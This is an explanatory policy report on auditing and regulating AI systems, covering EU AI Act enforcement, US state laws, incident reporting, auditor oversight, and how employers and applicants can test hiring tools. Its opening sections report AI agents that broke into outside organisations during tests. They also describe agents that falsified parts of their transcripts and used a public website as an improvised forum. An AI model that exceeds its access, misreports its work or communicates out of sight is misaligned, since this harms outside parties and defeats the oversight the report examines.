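In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

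By early December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter. So far, then, nobody has found that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the Act.

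The companies may not have to answer for these incidents under the Act, which "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending once a model is deployed, even if only inside the company. On that reading, the exemption depends largely on whether staff were already using the model for ordinary work or only testing it. Apollo adds that the rules for models used only internally remain uncertain.

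The argument for applying the Act is that it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

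The answer could differ between models in the same incident. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, its tests of that model did not take place "before" release.

There are good reasons to exempt experiments that affect nobody outside the laboratory, but these two affected other organisations. If the exemption covers such experiments too, the AI Office will have its weakest powers over unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

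### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 was the model for similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

The table draws on SB 53, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, gave input on the Illinois bill. Its summary of that law contains no deadline for reporting incidents and no information on which material goes only to the state.

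| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, with an audit duty for large ones |
| **What they publish** | Safety framework, report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Safety framework, updated yearly, and a report before each new or modified model |
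| **What goes only to the state** | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | Not stated in the summary |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Not stated in the summary |
| **Audit duty** | None | None | Yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

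Under SB 53, California receives much more information than it can check. The act gives the state no power to test a model, whereas Article 92 gives the EU that power. An official who doubts a company's summary of its internal risks can ask questions and pass the matter to the attorney general, but can't use the act to demand access and rerun the tests. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

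Illinois deals with part of this by requiring audits. Its act also sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The first audits are more than a year away.

### Which incidents a company has to report

The Hugging Face attack triggered no mandatory report under SB 53, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* The act requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", which it defines as four kinds of event:

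- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

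Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The last is more debatable, because some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the deception would count only if it also showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company makes that judgement first.

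The EU's duty is wider but vaguer. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the duty covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

OpenAI did not file a report on an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI didn't report another incident, in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised forum. This suggests that OpenAI reads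 "serious" narrowly, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the Act doesn't say clearly how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

A company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and it may not know much by then. The law firm explains that a first report may have gaps as long as the company records them. This is sensible, because a regulator can do more with an incomplete early report than with a complete one that arrives after the logs are gone.

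A clearer trigger would be any case in which a model enters someone else's system without permission, whether or not it does damage. That would have covered Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model entered. It would also produce more reports of minor events, so the regulator would need staff to sort them.

### Federal bills

The United States has no federal law that requires audits of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. In September 2026, OpenAI said it supported parts of the bill, the first time the company had backed a federal audit requirement (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

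Anthropic has circulated a different bill. In October, safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Such a federal law could therefore leave regulators with less than Illinois already requires, depending on which state duties it overrode.

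### Should regulators test models themselves?

A regulator's own testers don't need an invitation from the developer, and they don't lose a client if they publish bad results. They can ask several developers the same questions and compare the answers. They can also keep their tests secret for years, because they don't have to sell them.

Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, since a public body can test them without the developer's permission. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems.

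Staff are the main constraint. The unit that holds the EU's new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI covers one kind of risk and takes six people four months. At that rate, 36 people who did nothing else could finish 18 such studies a year. The EU's Code of Practice lists four kinds of systemic risk that developers always have to consider, so 18 studies would cover four or five models. The AI Office is adding 38 people (Fortune, 2026), but they also have to monitor companies and answer their questions.

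Private auditors can grow faster and specialise, and they are more likely to know the latest methods. The companies they audit can bear the cost. But private auditors may depend on those companies for future work.

Public employment doesn't remove such ties entirely. Officials may hope for a better-paid job at a company they supervise, and the pool of experts is small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on its law, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI and another writer to the state office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they do show how easily companies and their regulators can end up drawing on the same people. Governments also have interests of their own, such as protecting a national champion or using a model for defence.

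Secrecy is a problem with both government tests and private audits. A regulator can usually see more than a private auditor but may have to keep what it sees confidential. If it does, an employer choosing a hiring tool learns nothing from even a thorough government test. Like private auditors, regulators should at least publish which version they tested, for which risks and when.

These arguments rest on incentives and staff numbers, not measured results, and they favour a mixture of private and public auditing. Private auditors could do the regular work, while the regulator appoints the auditors for the most important cases, as Article 92 allows, and repeats some of their tests. The regulator needn't recheck many reports. If one audit report in five had a serious fault that repeating the tests would reveal, rechecking ten at random would give an 89% chance of finding at least one faulty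 report (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Who checks the auditors

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputation each time they approve a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. In 2002, after this and other scandals, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. No equivalent body inspects AI auditors yet.

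American states have started by addressing who may work as an AI auditor. California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licensing, and its lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027.

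A registry lets customers look up an auditor and lets the state revoke the auditor's registration after bad work. It can't show that a particular audit was good unless someone also reviews the auditor's files. A broad ban on unregistered audits could hamper academics and journalists, outsiders who have no commercial tie to the companies, so the definition of "audit" matters a great deal.

The EU is instead working on grades for outside evaluators. In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Evaluators should know the field of risk they are testing, and the developer should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants raised questions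 about how to score financial and management independence. Scoring this is hard while developers pay for most evaluations, because many of the people who know the models best would fail a strict standard.

Evaluators who work inside a company are also hard to grade, because confidentiality agreements may cover most of their past work. The AI Office has asked experts about this ahead of a workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also asks whether a regulator should do the grading, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Illinois's first mandatory audits are due in 2028, so there is about a year to settle such rules before a company's choice of auditor has legal consequences there.

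## What deployers can obtain from suppliers and test themselves

Deployers, unlike regulators, can't order companies to hand over records. An employer that buys a hiring tool depends on what the law requires suppliers to provide, what they publish voluntarily, what it can negotiate, and what it can learn by testing. Information about the model also has to reach the employer through the system provider.

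### From the model developer to the system provider

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must provide documentation to companies that build on their models. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to document older ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can use a standard form, while others must show that they comply in some other way. Free and open-source models are generally exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

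The *Model Documentation Form* has tick boxes beside each entry to show who may see it. Developers should give system providers the entries marked for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities get their entries only if the AI Office requests them, and only where strictly necessary. An employer that buys a finished tool isn't among the recipients.

| Entry | System provider | AI Office and national authorities |
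|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions, release dates, models it derives from | Unasked | On request |
| Proof that a model is genuine, such as a hash or the service's web address | No | On request |
| General design, in about 20 words | Unasked | On request |
| Number of parameters | A range, unasked | Exact for the AI Office, a range for national authorities |
| Intended or forbidden uses | Unasked | On request |
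| Tools, hardware and software needed to build on the model | Unasked | No |
| Types of training data, broad sources, how the developer processed it | Unasked | On request |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | On request |
| How the developer looked for bias in the data | No | On request |
| Training steps and reasons for the main design choices | No | On request |
| Computing power and energy used | No | On request |

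The entries for system providers are more useful for building a product than for judging one. The provider of the hiring tool learns that the developer collected text from the web, but not whether anyone checked that text for bias. It also doesn't receive the proof of authenticity, which could help it confirm which model it is using.

Developers have good reasons to keep their training methods from system providers, some of which compete with them. These reasons hardly apply to the entry on bias, which is a general description with a recommended length of 200 words. A developer that has signed the Code must have written this description before putting the model on the market, so a system provider can ask for it by name. The developer may refuse, but can't object that providing it would take too much work.

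The form has no entry for test results or known failures. Developers of the most capable models report those models' risks separately to the AI Office. A system provider has to ask the developer for further information, and the Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, gives the developer 14 days to answer except in exceptional circumstances. The provider must need the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own duties under the Act. The developer can still protect trade secrets.

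A request should therefore name the duty that the results would help meet. For example, a provider could explain that it must tell employers how accurately its tool ranks particular groups, and ask the developer for any results on ranking people, by sex and by model version. That is harder to refuse than "Please send your fairness tests", but the duty doesn't apply until December 2027, so the developer might reply that the provider doesn't need the results yet.

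Developers that sign the Code also agree to update their documentation and keep old versions for ten years after a model's release. A provider investigating a disputed ranking can ask for the documentation that was current when the ranking was produced. But the chapter doesn't require developers to warn providers before changing a model.

### What developers publish

Public documents fill some of these gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed each of 100 items. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

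The 17-point fall isn't a reliable measure of how developers' openness changed, because 55 of the items were new, only nine were unchanged, and several had become stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

These results matter most to a company that builds on a model:

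| Item | Developers that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Rules for naming and retiring versions | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

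A system provider can usually find out that a model has changed and how well it scores on the developer's chosen tests. It can rarely repeat those tests, and it can't tell how much of the test material was in the model's training data.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. One company had declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that do. A customer who hears the same excuse can cite those three as counterexamples.

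Asking suppliers for missing information also helps. After seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A single employer has less influence than a public ranking, but suppliers may have left out some information only because nobody asked for it.

The index covers the developers' main models as of May 2025, which newer models have since replaced. It also counts only public information, but customers may get more in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reports that developers increasingly share information privately.

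### From the system provider to the deployer

The AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, and providers of high-risk systems must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what these must contain. For the hiring tool, the main items are:

- its purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it
- foreseeable risks to people's rights, including from misuse
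- how well it works for particular groups, "when appropriate"
- how to interpret its scores and what human oversight it needs
- changes that the provider had already planned when it first assessed the tool's compliance
- maintenance, including how often to expect software updates
- how to collect, store and read its logs, where relevant

This would give the employer much of what it lacks today, but not a test account, the scoring formula or the name of the underlying model. Notice of planned changes doesn't cover changes not yet planned, such as a switch to a new model a year later.

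Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The main exception is for free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. The employer isn't a party to this agreement, but it can ask the provider whether one exists and whether it covers notice of model changes.

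An employer becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by instructing a general office assistant to rank résumés. The original supplier must then give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier has no such obligation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could be enough, so the employer should read them before repurposing the system.

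In July 2026, the European Union rewrote these rules on cooperation in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and made breaches punishable by fines. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems because, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Articles 13 and 25 now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. In the meantime, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, offers practical but non-binding advice in its *Transparency guideline*.

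The rules that apply from December 2027 will cover hiring tools already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer could therefore use an older tool for years without any legal right to proper instructions. A contract can require the provider to supply the information listed in Article 13, whatever the tool's age.

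### New York's experience with a duty on employers

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, offers some evidence of how such duties work in practice. It makes employers, rather than vendors, responsible for a yearly bias audit.

The auditor has to compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group, or how it scores them. The employer usually holds applicants' self-reported sex and race, but the scores may be on the vendor's servers, along with data from its other customers. The city's rules let employers share an audit based on pooled data if each has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The vendor is well placed to organise this because it knows all its customers, but the law doesn't require it to.

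Few audits appeared. About two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding audit results for only five companies. In *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool.

Some of the 373 employers probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that their tool didn't influence decisions enough for the law to cover it, a judgement the law largely leaves to them. Outsiders can't tell these cases from a breach, so the study uses the term "null compliance" instead of "non-compliance".

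In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the responsible city agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, did little checking on its own initiative and reviewed bias audits poorly. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

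The duty and the access ended up with different parties because the law regulates the use of a tool and not its sale. This has some logic, since the employer makes the hiring decision and is answerable for discrimination. Employers who can't lawfully use an unaudited tool can also be expected to press vendors to cooperate. But that pressure depends on enforcement, because an employer that risks little by publishing nothing has little reason to press its vendor.

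The EU's approach is better designed in this respect, because it puts duties on suppliers too. New York could similarly require vendors to give an employer's auditor the scores and version history. Whether the EU's rules will work better in practice depends on enforcement that hasn't begun.

### A procedure for deployers

An employer can do the following without waiting for any of these laws.

The employer should ask for the instructions for use, the latest test results, any audit report, the name and version of the underlying model, and the change log. It can first search for what the supplier has published. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent for such searches on six developers. On average, for each developer, the agent found information on 13 items that people had missed, but missed information on eight that people had found. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so someone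 has to check the results.

The employer should compare the version, date, job type, language and cut-off in each supplier document with its own. If a vendor tested English résumés for sales jobs, its figures are weak evidence about German résumés for nurses. If a document doesn't name a version, the employer should ask for it in writing.

An employer's main test on its own cases is the trial on past applicants described earlier. Employers with too few applicants to measure a small gap between men and women can still find gross errors by testing cases where the right answer is obvious.

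Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a journalist who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored six out of nine for English. A bias audit might not catch this fault, because a tool that scores everyone inaccurately can still treat all groups alike.

Tests for ethnic bias or bias against disabled people require sensitive personal data. Since July 2026, EU law has let deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, won't do. The employer must restrict access, record why it needed the data and delete the data afterwards. No other party may receive the data, so the employer can't simply send it to the vendor for analysis. Sex isn't legally classed as sensitive data, so comparing men and women requires only the usual data protection.

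For each applicant, the employer should log the date, the tool's version, the job description, the score, the cut-off and what the recruiter did. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant may complain later than that, so the employer should keep the logs until the deadline for legal claims has passed, as far as data protection law allows.

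The employer can check for changes to the tool by submitting the same set of test résumés every month. If a change altered the decision on 2% of résumés, a set of 200 typical résumés would have a 98% chance of including at least one whose decision changed (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). This assumes that the tool always gives the same answer to the same résumé between changes. If it doesn't, the employer should first submit the set several times in one day to see how much the results vary by chance.

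**Put the rights in the contract.** These clauses would cover the main gaps:

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| Notice of change | Thirty days' notice before changing the model, instructions, parser or scoring formula, with the old version available in the meantime |
| Testing | A test account with the same settings as the live tool, and permission to show the results to auditors and authorities |
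| Records | Scores, versions and logs in a format the employer can export, including after the contract ends |
| Audit | Access for an independent auditor, bound to secrecy, to the evidence behind the supplier's claims |
| Upstream suppliers | To seek the same notice and information from the model developer and pass it on |
| Exit | The right to leave without penalty if a new version fails the employer's test |

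Thirty days is only an example. A provider can't promise to keep an old model available longer than the developer does, so the employer should ask what notice the developer gives. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice as soon as possible afterwards.

### When a supplier refuses

If a supplier doesn't provide a document, the employer should first ask why. A supplier that never tested its tool on women poses a different problem from one that won't share the results. If the supplier fears a leak, an independent auditor could read the document instead. If it says it doesn't have the information, the employer should ask who does.

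| Refused item | Possible substitute | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Test results by group | The employer's own trial | Don't let the tool reject anyone |
| A test account | A pilot in which staff judge every applicant before seeing the score | Don't buy the tool |
| The model's name or notice of changes | Monthly runs of the fixed test set | Treat earlier results as out of date |
| Logs | The employer's own records of scores and decisions | Don't use the tool for decisions that may need explaining |
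| Access for an auditor | A recent independent audit of the same version, with its scope and exclusions | Rely only on claims that the employer can test |

A pilot is slower than a test account because staff have to read every résumé, but it uses real applicants and needs almost no cooperation from the supplier. The employer mustn't let the scores affect decisions until the pilot is over. In New York, an employer whose tool is covered by the law can't replace the required audit with a pilot. If the supplier's refusal makes the audit impossible, the employer has to stop using the tool.

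Small employers have little bargaining power individually, but several customers of one supplier can make the same request together or share the cost of an auditor. Any employer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can still choose another supplier. Once recruiters depend on the tool and the supplier's servers hold years of applicant records, a threat to leave is much less believable.

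## What end users and affected people can see, test and contest

A rejected applicant has no contract with the employer's supplier and nothing to bargain with. The recruiter can ignore the tool's ranking but has little time for each résumé.

The recruiter, as an end user, must judge one output now, while the applicant, as an affected person, has to find out about a past decision and challenge it. The model's weights help neither of them, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how the tool treated one applicant. A long technical report helps little more, because it might show that the tool is right 95% of the time but not whether it was right about this résumé.

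The recruiter needs something to check the output against, and a link to a source isn't always enough. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that a cited document may be out of date, inaccessible or unrelated to the claim, so the user has to open it and check. Institutions can guard against over-reliance with review procedures, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tax bill usually has nobody to catch a mistake. For that person, seeing the relevant passage beside each statement is probably more useful than an audit certificate.

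### Rights to notice and explanation

In the EU, an applicant may be able to use four rights:

| Right | Who must provide it | Applies from | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that one is dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50) | System provider | 2 August 2026 | People whom a system assesses without interacting with them |
| Notice of a high-risk system's part in a decision (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for hiring tools | Tools of an older design |
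| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer, on request | 2 August 2026 on paper | Uncertain effect before December 2027, no deadline for a reply |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR, the EU's data protection law) | Whoever controls the personal data | Already in force | Decisions that a person makes with a tool's help |

Under Article 50, providers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is one, unless this is obvious, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. William Fry, another law firm, gives chatbots and voice assistants as examples and reports that the European Commission reads the exception narrowly. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty starts in August. An applicant who answers a chatbot's interview questions should get a notice. Someone who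 uploads a résumé for a tool to rank in the background probably won't, because they never interact with the tool.

Article 26 would fill that gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must inform people when a listed high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, makes or helps make decisions about them. Under the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the notice should give the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

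The exemption for older tools limits this right too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarifies that the exemption also covers later copies of the same design if the provider sold the first copy before the duties start in December 2027. An applicant ranked by such a tool in 2030 may therefore still have no right to a notice under the Act.

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* limits this right to decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies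 only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere.

It is unclear when applicants can start using Article 86. The amended *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the amendment does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 against one before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, and that lawmakers chose not to delay it. Until a court or regulator settles the point, an applicant would be safer citing the GDPR as well.

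In a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an automated assessment rated a woman as too great a financial risk for a phone contract. The company refused to explain the result, partly because of trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitled her to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the assessment, according to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC.

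An employer may still object that a recruiter, not the software, made the decision. Article 86 is wider than the GDPR right because it also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output. This difference could matter a lot in hiring, where a person often has the final say, even if Article 86 has limited practical effect in general. A contribution published by AlgoSoc argues that its effect beside the GDPR right may be limited, partly because it covers only high-risk systems.

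Suppose the employer replies that the tool gave the applicant 58 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a lack of recent experience counted most. This would probably satisfy Article 86, and it would help an applicant whose last job the parser had missed, but it wouldn't show whether the tool gives women lower scores.

BEUC wants explanations that also help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to the supervisory authority under Article 85. This goes further than the wording of Article 86, and an employer may know little about the data. BEUC also proposes requiring deployers who refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed time. This change is more urgent because Article 86 sets no deadline, and an applicant can't easily challenge a deployer who doesn't reply.

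### How users audit a system together

Applicants can look for patterns by pooling their results. In a *user-led audit*, people who use a system or live with its decisions collect cases, look for an explanation and test it. For the hiring tool, it might go like this:

1. **Gather cases.** Members of a trade union compare refusals and notice that many of those rejected had taken a career break.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** They suspect that the tool marks people down for breaks, and agree what result would count against this.
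3. **Test it.** With the provider's permission, they submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the break. Suppose that in ten pairs only one version gets an interview, and each time it is the one without the break. If breaks made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰).
4. **Report it.** They send the provider and the employer all the pairs, including those where both versions got the same answer.

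Experts may not think to test how a system treats career breaks. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) explains that experts can lack the cultural knowledge or experience to recognise a harm, and that some faults appear only in uses they didn't foresee.

In an early experiment, *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues tested whether people without technical training could audit a whole system. Seventeen participants examined Perspective API, which rates how toxic online comments are. Each participant first rated about 20 comments. A program called IndieLabel then predicted how that person would rate the rest of a large dataset and showed where the predictions differed from Perspective API's ratings. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) reports that an audit of several topics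 took about half an hour.

The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that had received little attention. For example, the software missed veiled hate and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer used it as an insult, while others objected to any use. More data wouldn't settle such disagreements, so the developer has to choose a policy and defend it.

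Lam suggested adapting the method to software that rates job applicants. That would require a large set of applications, which rejected applicants don't have. The method also relies mostly on predicted opinions, so participants should check the predictions on the examples they report.

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied how people notice faults. Forty-five students tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and wrote 164 reports. About 74% of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they looked at those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. A few images can differ by chance, so this difference was a reason to test further.

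Each report had to describe what the student saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a corrected result would look like. Ten industry practitioners reviewed the workflow and its reports, and generally found the reports specific enough to act on. Another 84 people, recruited online, checked whether the reports were clear and their reasoning understandable. They did not test whether a reported fault would recur if someone ran the prompt again.

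Examples helped the students get started, and those who looked at more examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77). But they often submitted close variations of what they had seen. Showing students which topics others had neglected partly counteracted this, and 12 of the 45 said it had encouraged them to explore those topics.

AI agents can now do some of the searching for failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people tested an AI shopping assistant with and without agents that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change, so a hundred such reports may contain far fewer than a hundred independent human judgements. Four practitioners interviewed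 for the study wanted to know what the testers had covered, how to repeat each successful attack, and how well the agents worked.

### What complaints can't establish

Neither 4.0% nor 14.2% measures how often ordinary shoppers encounter a fault, because the testers were trying to cause one. Complaint counts don't measure this on their own either, because they also depend on how many people the system affects and how many of them notice a fault and write in.

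The number of complaints doesn't show how common a fault is. If 10,000 people apply through the hiring tool and ten complain, the tool could have failed 500 people, of whom 2% complained, or only ten people, all of whom complained. Comparing complaints between groups can mislead in the same way, for instance if a women's organisation has encouraged its members to report. And since many applicants don't know that a tool exists, an absence of complaints is little evidence that it works well.

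A single complaint can prove that a fault exists if someone else can reproduce it. Users can also give an auditor a hypothesis to test, but to find out how common the fault is, the auditor needs a representative sample or the employer's complete records, including the total number of applicants.

Even a few complaints can lead to a proper investigation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research on audits that users carried out on Twitter. In three cases, most participants posted only one tweet, but the company or a government authority responded by auditing the algorithm. These cases may be unusually successful, so they don't show how often companies ignore complaints.

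### Turning a complaint into evidence

Someone who suspects a fault should save:

- the whole input and output, or the job advertisement, résumé and refusal letter
- the date, time and time zone, and the product's version if it is visible
- the account settings and earlier conversation, if the product adapts to its user
- the results of repeated attempts, including those where nothing went wrong.

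Repeating the question matters because the same model may answer it differently each time. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even with the randomness setting at zero. A company that tries once to reproduce a fault and fails hasn't refuted the complaint. The date lets the company find the right version of the model and the matching entry in the deployer's logs.

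Earlier conversations matter because some faults develop as a person uses a product. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with personalised tools. An auditor who types a user's question into a new account might not reproduce the fault.

Testing can also expose people to legal action. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) lists claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or evading a product's terms of service. A 2021 US Supreme Court decision may have narrowed the main federal law against hacking, but it didn't fully reassure researchers. Several commenters on the US government's plans therefore asked for a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects good-faith research from such claims.

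A safe harbour should cover ordinary users as well as academics, provided they use their own accounts or invented data, avoid harming others and report what they find. This is not enough for hiring tools, because a fake application wastes recruiters' time and could push a real person off a shortlist. Providers could avoid this by giving trade unions and consumer organisations access to a test account.

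The report then has to reach someone who must act on it. Even business customers can struggle to find such a person. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the company's only recourse was an online form.

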